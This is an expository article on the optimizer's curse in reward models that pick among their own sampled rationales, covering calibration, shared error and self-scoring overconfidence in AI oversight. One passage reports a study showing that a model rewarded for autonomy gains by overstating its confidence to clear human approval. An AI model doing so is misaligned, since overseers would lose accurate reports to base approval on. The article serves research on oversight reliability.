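# The Optimizer's Curse in Reward Models That Choose Among Their Own Rationales

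## What does a reward model do when it chooses among its own rationales?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks another model's responses. Developers use it mainly in training, where a language model produces responses, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known procedure of this sort, the reward model stands in for people, who could not judge every response. After training, a reward model can also be used in best-of-n selection, where a system generates several responses to one request and the reward model picks the one the user sees. In oversight, reward models check an AI system's output, such as a code change or a proof, before a person relies on it.

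Many reward models output only a number. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) explains that developers usually build one by replacing a language model's word-producing layer with one that produces a single number, then training the model on pairs of responses to widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A generative reward model keeps the word-producing layer and writes an analysis, from which it draws its judgement. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* receives a request and two responses, writes a long chain of reasoning, and must finish by naming one of the two, with no ties allowed. A rationale is one such analysis, and its verdict is the judgement it reaches.

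A number-only model will nearly always return the same number when run twice on the same input, which is why Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, expect little from sampling it repeatedly. A generative reward model's output can vary because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. One different token early in the analysis can lead it to another line of code or another criterion, and from there to another verdict.

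How often the verdict changes depends on the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that task. The median task had a rate of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan picked pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so the average partly reflects sensitivity to position and is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose the most probable token, reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as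 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Open-ended reviews vary more because the model has to find the problem as well as judge it. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from real code changes, one model reviewed the same changes in five independent runs. It found only 27 of the known problems in all five runs.

### One code change, sixteen rationales

Suppose a programmer edits a function that splits a list into pages, and its loop now runs one step further than before. A generative reward model reviews the change, and the system samples n = 16 rationales, where n is the number sampled for one case. Six end in "bug", on the grounds that the loop now reads past the end of the list. Ten end in "no bug", mostly because of a length check earlier in the function that would make the extra step harmless.

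A scorer then gives each rationale a score between 0 and 1. The "bug" rationales get 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.55. The "no bug" rationales get 0.93, 0.86, 0.80, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.60. The system keeps the rationale with 0.96, discards the other fifteen and reports a bug. Readers of the report see one confident argument with a high score, but not the ten rationales that found no bug.

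In top-score selection, a reward model keeps only the rationale with the highest score. This exposes it to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. A score of 0.96 may be less trustworthy when it is the highest of sixteen than when it comes from a single sample.

### Where the score comes from

The easiest score to obtain is stated confidence. The prompt asks the model to end its rationale with something like "I am 80% sure". Any model that can follow the instruction can do this, but the number is often unreliable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes earlier evidence as mixed, with useful results on question answering but many stated confidences that were too high or bunched on round numbers. Bunching is a particular problem for selection because if seven of sixteen rationales end in "90% sure" and none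 goes higher, the choice among those seven is arbitrary. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, adds that reinforcement learning can worsen the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

Token probabilities provide a score without asking the model to state one. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write, and some providers let the system read these probabilities. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the standard definition of a generative reward model's score, which is the logarithm of the probability of the verdict token, such as "A", after the model has written its explanation. The explanation is part of the input by then, so a one-sided explanation can push the probability of its own verdict close to 1, whether or not it is sound.

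*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities differently. Its verifier grades a solution on a 20-step scale, but instead of taking the most probable grade, it averages all the grades, weighted by probability. If the model puts 0.5 on grade 16, 0.3 on 17 and 0.2 on 18, the ordinary score is 16 and the averaged score is 16.7. The verifier then averages these scores over repeated evaluations and several criteria. The finer scores make ties less likely. With ordinary whole-number grades, 27% of the paper's comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ended in ties. The paper applies the method to solutions, but a system could grade rationales the same way.

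A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ for the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be reliable on one but not the other, so anyone who reports a model's "confidence" has to say which they measured.

A third source is a second pass, in which the same model receives the finished rationale in a new prompt and grades it. One version, P(True), shows the model its own answer and uses the probability the model assigns to the token "True" as the score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this on 50 graduate-level science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.19 for P(True), 0.21 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers. Fifty questions are too few to rank the three methods, but all three correlations are weak. *DeepSeekMath-V2*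 (2025) presents a more elaborate version, in which one model both writes and verifies mathematical proofs, and an added step called meta-verification checks the verifier's analyses for invented errors.

Grading an argument without a reference to compare it with is hard even for a model that didn't write it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and asked three outside models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. All three did much better when asked to measure how much a critique overlapped with one written by a person.

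The remaining source is a separate scorer, a model trained on labelled rationales to predict which ones are good. Wang and colleagues trained one, and DeepSeek's system, described below, includes another.

Only the first three of these sources are literally self-scoring, since the weights that wrote the rationale also produce its score. Scoring by any other model doesn't count, though a separately trained scorer may have started from the same base model and inherited some of the same weaknesses. The practical worry with self-scoring is that the model will repeat its mistakes. If it misreads the length check while writing its review, it may well misread it again while grading.

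### From sixteen scores to one verdict

Top-score selection is one way among several to turn the samples into a verdict. The rule matters, as the invented review shows.

| Rule | What the system does with the 16 rationales | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score selection | Keeps the one scored 0.96 | Bug |
| Majority vote | Ignores the scores and counts verdicts, 10 to 6 | No bug |
| Averaging | Turns each score into a probability of a bug and takes the mean, 0.47 | No bug, narrowly |
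| Filter, then vote | Keeps the eight highest scores and counts verdicts, 5 to 3 | Bug |

Averaging treats a "no bug" rationale scored 0.93 as a 0.07 probability of a bug. This makes sense only if the score is the probability that the verdict is right. Voting does not need that assumption, but it gives a careless rationale the same weight as a careful one. It also gives the reader a count but no argument, unless the system shows a rationale from the winning side.

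Working systems use several of these rules, often in combination. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) includes an example of top-score selection. A model writes one video caption and several critiques of it, a reward model trained to evaluate critiques scores them, and only the highest-scoring critique guides the revision. Code-review products tend to filter. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin runs five reviewers in parallel, each looking at the change from a different angle, scores every finding from 0 to 100 for confidence, and by default posts only those that reach 80. *Bug bot efficiency*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, quotes the company's description of an early version of its reviewer, Bugbot. That version made eight passes with the parts of the change in random order, grouped similar bugs, dropped any that only one pass had found, and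 sent the rest to a validator model. Cursor calls the dropping step majority voting, though on this description a bug found in two of the eight passes would survive it. *SWR-Bench* instead tried an extra model call that merges all the reviews into a new one.

### DeepSeek-GRM

The best-documented case of a reward model sampling and filtering its own rationales is DeepSeek-GRM. Liu and colleagues built it in several sizes, and the main one starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google. Given a request and one or more responses, the model first writes principles, which are the criteria for judging responses to that request. It then critiques the responses using those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Here, a rationale is the principles and critique together, and its verdict is the set of scores.

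The system repeats this n times at temperature 0.5, shuffling the responses before sampling so that no response profits from its place in the list. It then adds up the numbers. If s(i, j) is what rationale j gives to response i, the total for that response is

S(i) = s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, n),

and the response with the highest total wins. Liu and colleagues call this voting, but since every response gets the same number of ratings it ranks responses exactly as averaging would. With n = 32 the totals can run from 32 to 320, which lets the system separate two responses that would both get an 8 from a single rationale.

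Some rationales will be bad, through chance or through the model's own limits, and a plain sum counts them in full. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to give each rationale a single number. The system ranks the n rationales by that number, keeps the top half, and sums only their ratings. The share it keeps is adjustable, and one setting they tried keeps a single rationale, which is top-score selection. (How these settings compare in accuracy is a matter for the evidence on choosing against voting.)

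The meta reward model outputs only a number. It was trained from the same Gemma-2-27B base as DeepSeek-GRM, partly on rationales that DeepSeek-GRM had produced, so a closely related model selects the rationales rather than the one that wrote them. When there are several responses to compare, a rationale gets the positive training label if its ratings put the truly best response first. The label includes no separate check on the argument, even though Liu and colleagues describe the meta reward model's job as identifying whether the principles and critique are correct.

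### What a score can mean

That gap between the description and the label is common because people use the word "score" for several different quantities. A score may measure how good the argument is, which here means whether the rationale names the right line, traces what the loop does and deals with the length check. It may be the probability that the verdict is right. Or it may be the reward that the judged response deserves, like the 1-to-10 ratings in DeepSeek-GRM. In the code review, a rationale that makes an excellent case that the change has a serious bug should score high on the first two measures, while the change itself deserves a low reward. A system that picked the rationale with the highest reward would therefore pick the most lenient review.

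A reward model can also reach the right verdict with a bad argument, because with only two possible verdicts it can be right by luck or by relying on a superficial cue. Wang and colleagues report that 20–30% of the right verdicts from leading generative reward models came with flawed critiques, and for one small open model the figure was 44%. They counted a critique as flawed if it overlapped poorly with what human annotators had written, so they will have counted some sound arguments as flawed because the annotators did not think of them. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

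Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, a pair of advertising texts written to a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the text that human experts preferred. The reasons from o3 matched three of the experts' four, including that the other text exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. The reasons from o3-mini, which included the winning text's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", matched none. A scorer that tracks only verdicts should rate these two rationales alike, although a human reviewer deciding whether to trust the reasoning would rate them differently.

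Which meaning applies decides what it would take to show that a score is too high. For the quality of an argument, the comparison is with a careful human assessment of that argument, and for a reward it is with the ratings or preferences that the reward model is meant to predict. For the probability of a right verdict, the comparison is with how often such verdicts turn out right. Scores that pass this last comparison are calibrated: of the verdicts scored 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols,

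P(verdict is right | score = s) = s.

Checking this requires cases labelled with the right verdict by a trusted source. A common measure is the expected calibration error. After verdicts are grouped by score, it is the average gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect, but a low error can mislead. If 70% of a model's verdicts are right and its scorer gives every verdict 0.7, the error is zero, yet the scores are useless for choosing among rationales. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* adds a measure of how widely the scores spread, largely for this reason.

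Calibration is always relative to a set of verdicts. A scorer can be calibrated across all the rationales a system samples and still overrate the ones the system selects.

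## What is the optimizer's curse, and how large is it?

Scores can be right on average and still be too high for the options that win. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about decision analysis. They showed that if a company estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate, it should expect that project to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

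If an estimate is unbiased, repeated estimates of the same option would average to its true value. For a rationale, the true value is whatever the score is meant to measure. The unbiased score of a randomly chosen rationale is therefore right on average. This stops being true when a system compares all the scores and keeps the highest. A rationale can come top because it is good or because its score is too high, and usually both contribute.

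*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof as a pair of inequalities. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The two may differ.

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have won.
2. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value, since no option has a higher one.

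The winner therefore starts from an estimate that is at least as high and a true value that is no higher, so

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value.

The estimates do not determine which option is best, so selection has no effect on the right-hand side, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The overstatement on the left-hand side must therefore average zero or more.

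Suppose the best rationale is worth 0.80 but scores 0.77, while another is worth 0.72 but scores 0.85. The system picks the second, whose score is 0.13 too high. If the errors had gone the other way, the best rationale would have won, also with a score that was too high. The winning score is almost never an underestimate, because underestimated rationales tend to lose.

The proof holds for any number of options and any shape of error distribution, whether or not the errors are independent. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the overstatement is positive unless the best option is certain to be chosen.

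### From a direction to a size

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size. Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. In general, when three options are equally good and their estimates have errors like these, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 85% of the standard deviation.

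The highest of the three estimates is below zero only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. With more options this becomes rarer, and the average overstatement rises to 1.03 standard deviations for four options and 1.54 for ten. The rise slows because each new option has to beat all the earlier ones. When the options are equally good, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of doing so.

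Smith and Winkler describe options of equal value as, in a sense, the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the options differ, the best one is chosen more often and the overstatement shrinks. The 2006 paper showed it shrinking much too fast because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The table gives distances and overstatements in standard deviations of the estimates.

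| Distance between true values | Overstatement printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters to anyone who hopes that clear differences in quality will eliminate the problem. At a distance of one, the best option wins nearly three times in four, yet the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54, rather than the old figure of 0.22. Part of the reason is that the best option is more likely to win when its estimate is too high. The uncorrected figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes of December 2019.

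### Shared error and own error

These examples assume that each estimate's error is independent of the others. Smith and Winkler also considered correlated errors. For example, two options might be equally good, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's overstatement averages half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, they don't affect which option wins. Both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's overstatement averages zero.

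Rationales for one case come from the same model and usually go to the same scorer, so their errors will be partly the same. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, have a model that handles this. Their subject is language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small test, but the model carries over to rationales:

score = true value + shared error + own error.

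Shared error is the part of the error common to all rationales on a case. If the scorer adds 0.05 to all sixteen scores because this piece of code is easy to follow, that 0.05 is shared error. Own error is the part that differs from one rationale to the next, as when the scorer overrates one argument because it is fluently written. In the model, true values and own errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, and own errors average zero.

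Let t be the standard deviation of the true values within a case, and e the standard deviation of the own errors. Shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the differences between them. The standard deviation of the scores within the case, σ, is then given by σ² = t² + e². The reliability ratio is the share of this variation that reflects real differences:

h² = t² / (t² + e²).

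If h² is 1, the scores rank the rationales perfectly. If it is 0, the ranking is pure chance.

The overstatement can be derived in three steps. First, the winner's score exceeds the case's average score by σ × M(n) on average, where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. M(n) is 0 for n = 1, about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.07 for n = 32.

Second, only part of that lead reflects higher true value. Under the model's assumptions, a share h² of a rationale's lead in score comes, on average, from higher true value and the remaining 1 − h² from its own error, the same proportions as in the variation in scores. The winner's true value therefore exceeds the average true value by h² × σ × M(n).

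Third, the unreal part of the lead is overstatement, and any shared error comes on top:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × M(n) + mean shared error.

Only the first term grows with n. If a scorer rates every rationale too high by the same amount, it overstates a single rationale as much as the best of sixteen. Sampling more rationales cannot reveal this because the error raises every score equally.

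### The 0.90 rationale that is worth 0.74

Suppose the rationales on a case have true values with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The scorer's own error has a standard deviation of 0.10, and there is no shared error. These figures are invented, but they produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.11, close to the value of about 0.12 for the sixteen scores in the code review above.

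With these figures, σ² = 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, so σ is 0.112, and h² = 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2. This means a fifth of the variance in scores reflects real differences between rationales. For n = 16, the winner's score exceeds the average by 0.112 × 1.77, or about 0.197. A fifth of that lead, 0.039, is real, so the winner scores about 0.90 but its true value is about 0.74.

| n | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner | Overstatement |
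|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.723 | 0.092 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.739 | 0.158 |
| 32 | 0.931 | 0.746 | 0.185 |

With a single rationale, the score is not overstated on average, because there is no selection. Choosing among four rationales produces more than half the overstatement of choosing among 16. Going from 16 to 32 doubles the sampling compute and adds 0.034 to the winning score, but only 0.007 to the winner's true value.

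A better choice can have a lower winning score. If a more careful scorer halves each score's own error to 0.05, h² rises to 0.5. The top-scoring rationale of sixteen then scores lower, at about 0.82, but its true value is 0.76 instead of 0.74. A developer who chose the scorer with the higher winning score would get the less accurate one.

In every row of the table with more than one rationale, the winner is better than a rationale picked at random, which would be worth 0.70. Choosing the top score therefore works in this model, and the only error is that the winner's score overstates its value. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, likewise argues that the decisions are not bad but the naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. More sampling can make the chosen rationale worse only if the errors break the model's assumptions, for instance if a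 scorer makes rare but very large mistakes.

How good the choice is and how accurate its score is are separate quantities, and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect them. They study A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups and adopts the one that does best. A company may want to know how far the winning estimate exceeds the winner's own true value, which is what overstatement means here. It may also ask how far the estimate exceeds the true value of the best version, or how much it lost by not choosing that version. The last of these is regret, and the three are linked:

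overstatement = (winning estimate − best true value) + regret.

In the example, the best of the sixteen rationales is worth 0.70 + 0.05 × 1.77, or 0.788 on average. The winning score of 0.897 is 0.109 higher than that. The system usually picks a different rationale and loses 0.049 as a result. Together, these two amounts make up the overstatement of 0.158. The loss of 0.049 is the regret, which depends only on which rationale the system picks, so a correction that lowers the winning score without changing the ranking does not reduce it.

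### Unbiased is not the same as calibrated

In the example, a lone rationale that scored 0.90 would also be worth only 0.74 on average, because the model's second step applies to any rationale with a given lead, however many others it competed against. A larger n makes it more likely that the highest score will be this high. About 4% of single rationales would score 0.90 or more, whereas the highest of sixteen does so nearly half the time. Across single rationales, underestimates at the low end offset the rare overestimates, but selecting the highest score discards those underestimates.

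The scores in the example are therefore unbiased but not calibrated. Scores are unbiased if they average to the true value of whatever is being scored, and calibrated if the options that receive a given score have true values that average to that score. If each score on a case were calibrated given all the other scores on that case, the winning score would also be right on average. Bayesian corrections are meant to produce such scores by pulling each one towards an average.

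A scorer that is calibrated across many cases can still be subject to the optimizer's curse. It may be calibrated because it distinguishes easy cases from hard ones, giving scores of about 0.9 where most rationales are right and about 0.6 where many are wrong. The differences between its scores within a single case could still be mostly noise, and choosing the top-scoring rationale depends only on those differences.

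The distinction matters most when the score is the probability that a verdict is right. A verdict is either right or wrong, so its true value is 1 or 0. An unbiased score would have to average 1 for right verdicts and 0 for wrong ones, which no realistic scorer achieves. Smith and Winkler's theorem therefore does not apply directly to such scores. The normal model is only a rough guide to them, partly because it has no upper limit, while a probability cannot exceed 1. The mechanism is still the same, because if part of the difference between scores is noise, the highest score will tend to be one that noise has raised.

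The calculation also assumes that the scorer's errors are independent across rationales, and they may not be. If the scorer misreads the length check in the code review, it will overrate all the rationales that found a bug and underrate those that did not. This error differs between rationales, so it counts as own error, but it is shared within each of the two groups instead of being independent across all sixteen rationales. M(16) is then the wrong multiplier, and drawing more rationales will not average out the mistake.

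A cut-off can produce the curse without any comparison between candidates. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change that is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The system adopts the change only if it measures better than the current version. The error averages zero across all such tests, but the measured gain of adopted changes is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. A code-review tool that posts only findings scored 80 or more selects in a similar way, even if it has just one finding to consider.

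### The winner's curse, surprises and cattle

The idea of the optimizer's curse is older than the name. According to Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first discussed the version for auctions in 1971. When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land, each relies on its own experts' estimate of how much oil is there. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one is likely to win, and to find less oil than it expected. The engineers said that a company should feel "ill" after winning against 50 others. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper in the journal *Operations Research*, built a formal model of their argument and found that it held much more generally.

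An auction of this kind corresponds to h² = 0 in the noise model, because all the bidders are estimating the same object and every difference between their estimates is error. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. Thaler reports that the students' estimates averaged $5.13 and the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners overpaid even though the shared error was well below zero.

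Other researchers found the same pattern outside auctions. Thaler cites a 1974 paper by Brown on companies that consider many investment projects and fund a few. The funded projects tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections for the full list are unbiased. In 1984 Harrison and March called the gap between the estimate and the result "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler adopted. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring a new professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to disappoint. In the table above, true value and overstatement likewise both rise with n.

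Regression to the mean underlies all of these. It is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one, because chance helped to make the first one extreme. Animal breeders have long described it with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents exceed the average of their generation and R is how far their offspring exceed that same average. If the parents are 10 units above average and h² is 0.2, the offspring will be about 2 units above. Hu and Tang point out that the same equation relates a winner's lead in score (S) to its lead in true value (R).

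### A check against real selections

Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models from the Qwen family. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its own instruction for a task, such as classifying questions or solving arithmetic problems. The researchers ran every version on 600 test questions. They used a small part of those questions to pick the best of the four versions and the rest to measure how well it really performed. They repeated this with 200 different splits of the questions.

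The formula predicts what share of the winner's measured lead over the average version will survive on the other questions. Across nine settings and selection tests of 8 to 256 questions, the prediction missed the observed share by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of true effects. Assuming a normal distribution overestimated the share where a few versions were extremely bad, because they increased t without making the good versions easier to tell apart. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead survived, depending on the setting.

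Hu and Tang also looked at 72 first-round changes that such systems had adopted in normal operation, using a separate pilot run to set the model's inputs. With 16 selection questions, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the model had predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, it was too high by 3.2 points, and the model had predicted 3.8. The model was much less accurate for individual settings. At 16 questions, the gain was too high by 1.9 points in one setting, where the model predicted 5.9, and by 12.9 points in another, where it predicted 7.0. They interpret the results as showing that the model agrees with the measurements on average but does not reliably predict the overstatement in any one setting.

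These tests may suit the formula better than rationales do. An instruction's score was the share of questions it answered correctly, so its error came from which questions happened to be in the test. Such errors are unbiased, and their size can be calculated from the answers. Neither property is guaranteed when a reward model grades arguments. Its error may be larger or smaller than the 0.10 in the example, and sixteen scores alone give σ but not how much of it is noise.

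## Does the highest-scored rationale look more reliable than it is?

We can check the scores for consistency without knowing how noisy the scorer is. In the code review, six of the sixteen rationales concluded that the change has a bug, so those six verdicts are all right or all wrong. If a score is the probability that the verdict is right, all six scores should be equal, but they ranged from 0.55 to 0.96.

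The rationales can still differ as arguments. One may trace the loop line by line while another guesses, and the careful trace is better evidence of a bug. But if the trace makes a bug more likely, it makes all six "bug" verdicts more likely to be right, so the top rationale's higher score is no reason to trust its verdict more than the other five. The six scores average 0.83. By reporting the highest, the system adds 0.13 that is unrelated to whether the loop reads past the end of the list.

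*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) builds this fact into a scorer for mathematics problems. The verifier predicts whether each of up to 64 answers to a problem is right, then averages the predictions (as log-odds) over mathematically equivalent answers, so that equivalent answers get the same score.

The difference between the two groups of rationales does bear on the verdict. The "no bug" scores average 0.74, so "bug" has a narrow lead. But the two averages can't both be right, because exactly one verdict is true and their probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.57. The scorer is therefore overconfident about at least one verdict before any selection takes place.

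If the score measures the quality of the argument instead, each rationale has its own true value and the optimizer's curse applies in its usual form. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method for training generative reward models. The method rates each rationale for soundness, coverage and support for the decision, and checks the verdict separately. Even when every sampled verdict on a case is right, it uses the ratings to train the model towards the better rationales. Two rationales for the verdict "bug" can properly score 0.96 and 0.55 for argument quality, but neither score is the probability of a bug.

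### The error that all the scores share

Shared error changes the reported score but not the ranking. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) similarly points out that when a judge picks one of several responses, the choice depends on the order of the scores within that prompt, not on whether their overall level is right. A developer who checks only whether the system chooses well will therefore never notice a shared error.

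For Hu and Tang, shared error averaged zero because it changed with each new set of test questions. A reward model uses the same scorer for every case, so the scorer's biases persist. Overconfidence seems to be one of them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites several studies that found language-model judges badly overconfident when their scores came from token probabilities.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives some idea of how large scoring errors can be. It used three judge models to score the same outputs. When one judge scored an output ten times, the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.043 and 0.054 on average, depending on the metric. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221. On the faithfulness metric, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. This difference persisted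 across outputs, so at least one judge was consistently wrong, even though each was fairly consistent when it scored the same output again.

If each output's score had its own error of 0.05, the highest of sixteen equally good outputs would look about 0.09 too good. The judges in *MÖVE* often differed by more than that, so shared error may matter more than selection does. But the 0.05 estimate comes from scoring the same text ten times, which leaves out errors that depend on the text, such as a preference for fluent writing. These errors differ from one rationale to the next, so the true own error is probably larger. Shared error may be larger too, because comparing three judges cannot reveal a mistake that all three make.

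Shared error matters even more once scores are averaged. *CyclicJudge* (2026) divided the variance in judges' scores into parts due to the question, the generated response and the judge. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, the question accounted for the largest part of the variance in single scores. Averaging over many questions and responses shrinks the question and response parts but not the judge's constant offset, which accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the result for the whole benchmark. Yagubyan found something similar with verdicts, as the two judges agreed on the better response for only 76% of the tasks even after all the repeated runs.

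### The same answer, as the model's own and as the user's

A model that scores its own work may score it higher simply because the work is its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) by changing who appeared to have given an answer. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and put one of the four options into a conversation as the answer. In one version, the option appeared in the model's turn, as though the model had written it. In the other, it appeared in the user's turn. The model then rated its confidence that the answer was right. They repeated this for all four options, so the model rated the wrong answers as well as the right one.

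They obtained the ratings in three ways: with P(True), as a stated percentage, and on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
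|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| MMLU, without listed options | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, GPT-5.2 only | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.22 |

The gap was in the same direction in every row, but its size was hard to predict. On multiple-choice MMLU, Qwen3 30B had the smallest gap of the six open models when scored with P(True), at 0.07, and the largest when scored with stated percentages, at 0.35. A developer therefore could not correct one kind of score by subtracting the gap measured for another.

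Ownership also accounts for only part of the overconfidence. A model's confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the kind of score, even when the answers appeared to come from the user. It rose to between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. The code review has the same fault, since the averages for "bug" and "no bug" add up to 1.57 instead of 1.

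The boost was largest for a group of wrong answers. The models gave these almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own. An equal boost for every answer would be a shared error that raised the reported confidence without affecting the choice. This uneven boost also narrows the gap between right and wrong answers, which makes the ranking less reliable.

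The researchers inserted the answers in the multiple-choice experiment themselves, so it measures the effect of an answer appearing to be the model's own, not of the model reasoning its way to it. The prompts for stated percentages also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording changed along with the position. The result applies most directly to a reward model that states its confidence at the end of its rationale, since the rationale is then in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend using a second pass that presents the rationale as text from the user, which made the scores less overconfident in their tests.

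Training can also make a rationale look more reliable than it is. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that a model rewarded both for accurate confidence and for acting without human approval gains by overstating its confidence when an accurate report would fall just short of approval.

Self-scores can also fail completely to identify a model's better answers. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, rated its own answers to difficult multiple-choice questions with P(True). Across 192,512 ratings, 35.4% of the answers were right, but in the highest-rated quarter, slightly fewer were right, at 32.1%. The paper attributes this to the model's small size and high sampling temperature, and does not expect it everywhere.

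### Why it is not enough to calibrate scores one at a time

A developer can correct the average error in the scores by collecting labelled cases, sampling one rationale for each, and adjusting the scores until they match the share of correct verdicts. The winning rationale's score can still be too high, as a small invented example shows.

Half the cases are easy and half are hard. Verdicts are right 90% of the time on easy cases and 50% of the time on hard ones. The scorer rates each rationale "high" or "low". A rationale scores "high" with probability 0.9 on an easy case and 0.1 on a hard one. Within a case, the score is unrelated to whether the verdict is right.

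For a single rationale that scores "high",

P(right) = (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.86.

The developer therefore reports 0.86 for "high" and, by a similar calculation, 0.54 for "low". Both numbers are exactly right for single rationales.

Now the system samples sixteen rationales and keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random among ties. On an easy case, at least one rationale is practically certain to score "high". On a hard case, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.81. When the winner scores "high",

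P(right) = (1.00 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.5) / (1.00 + 0.81) = 0.72.

The system still reports 0.86.

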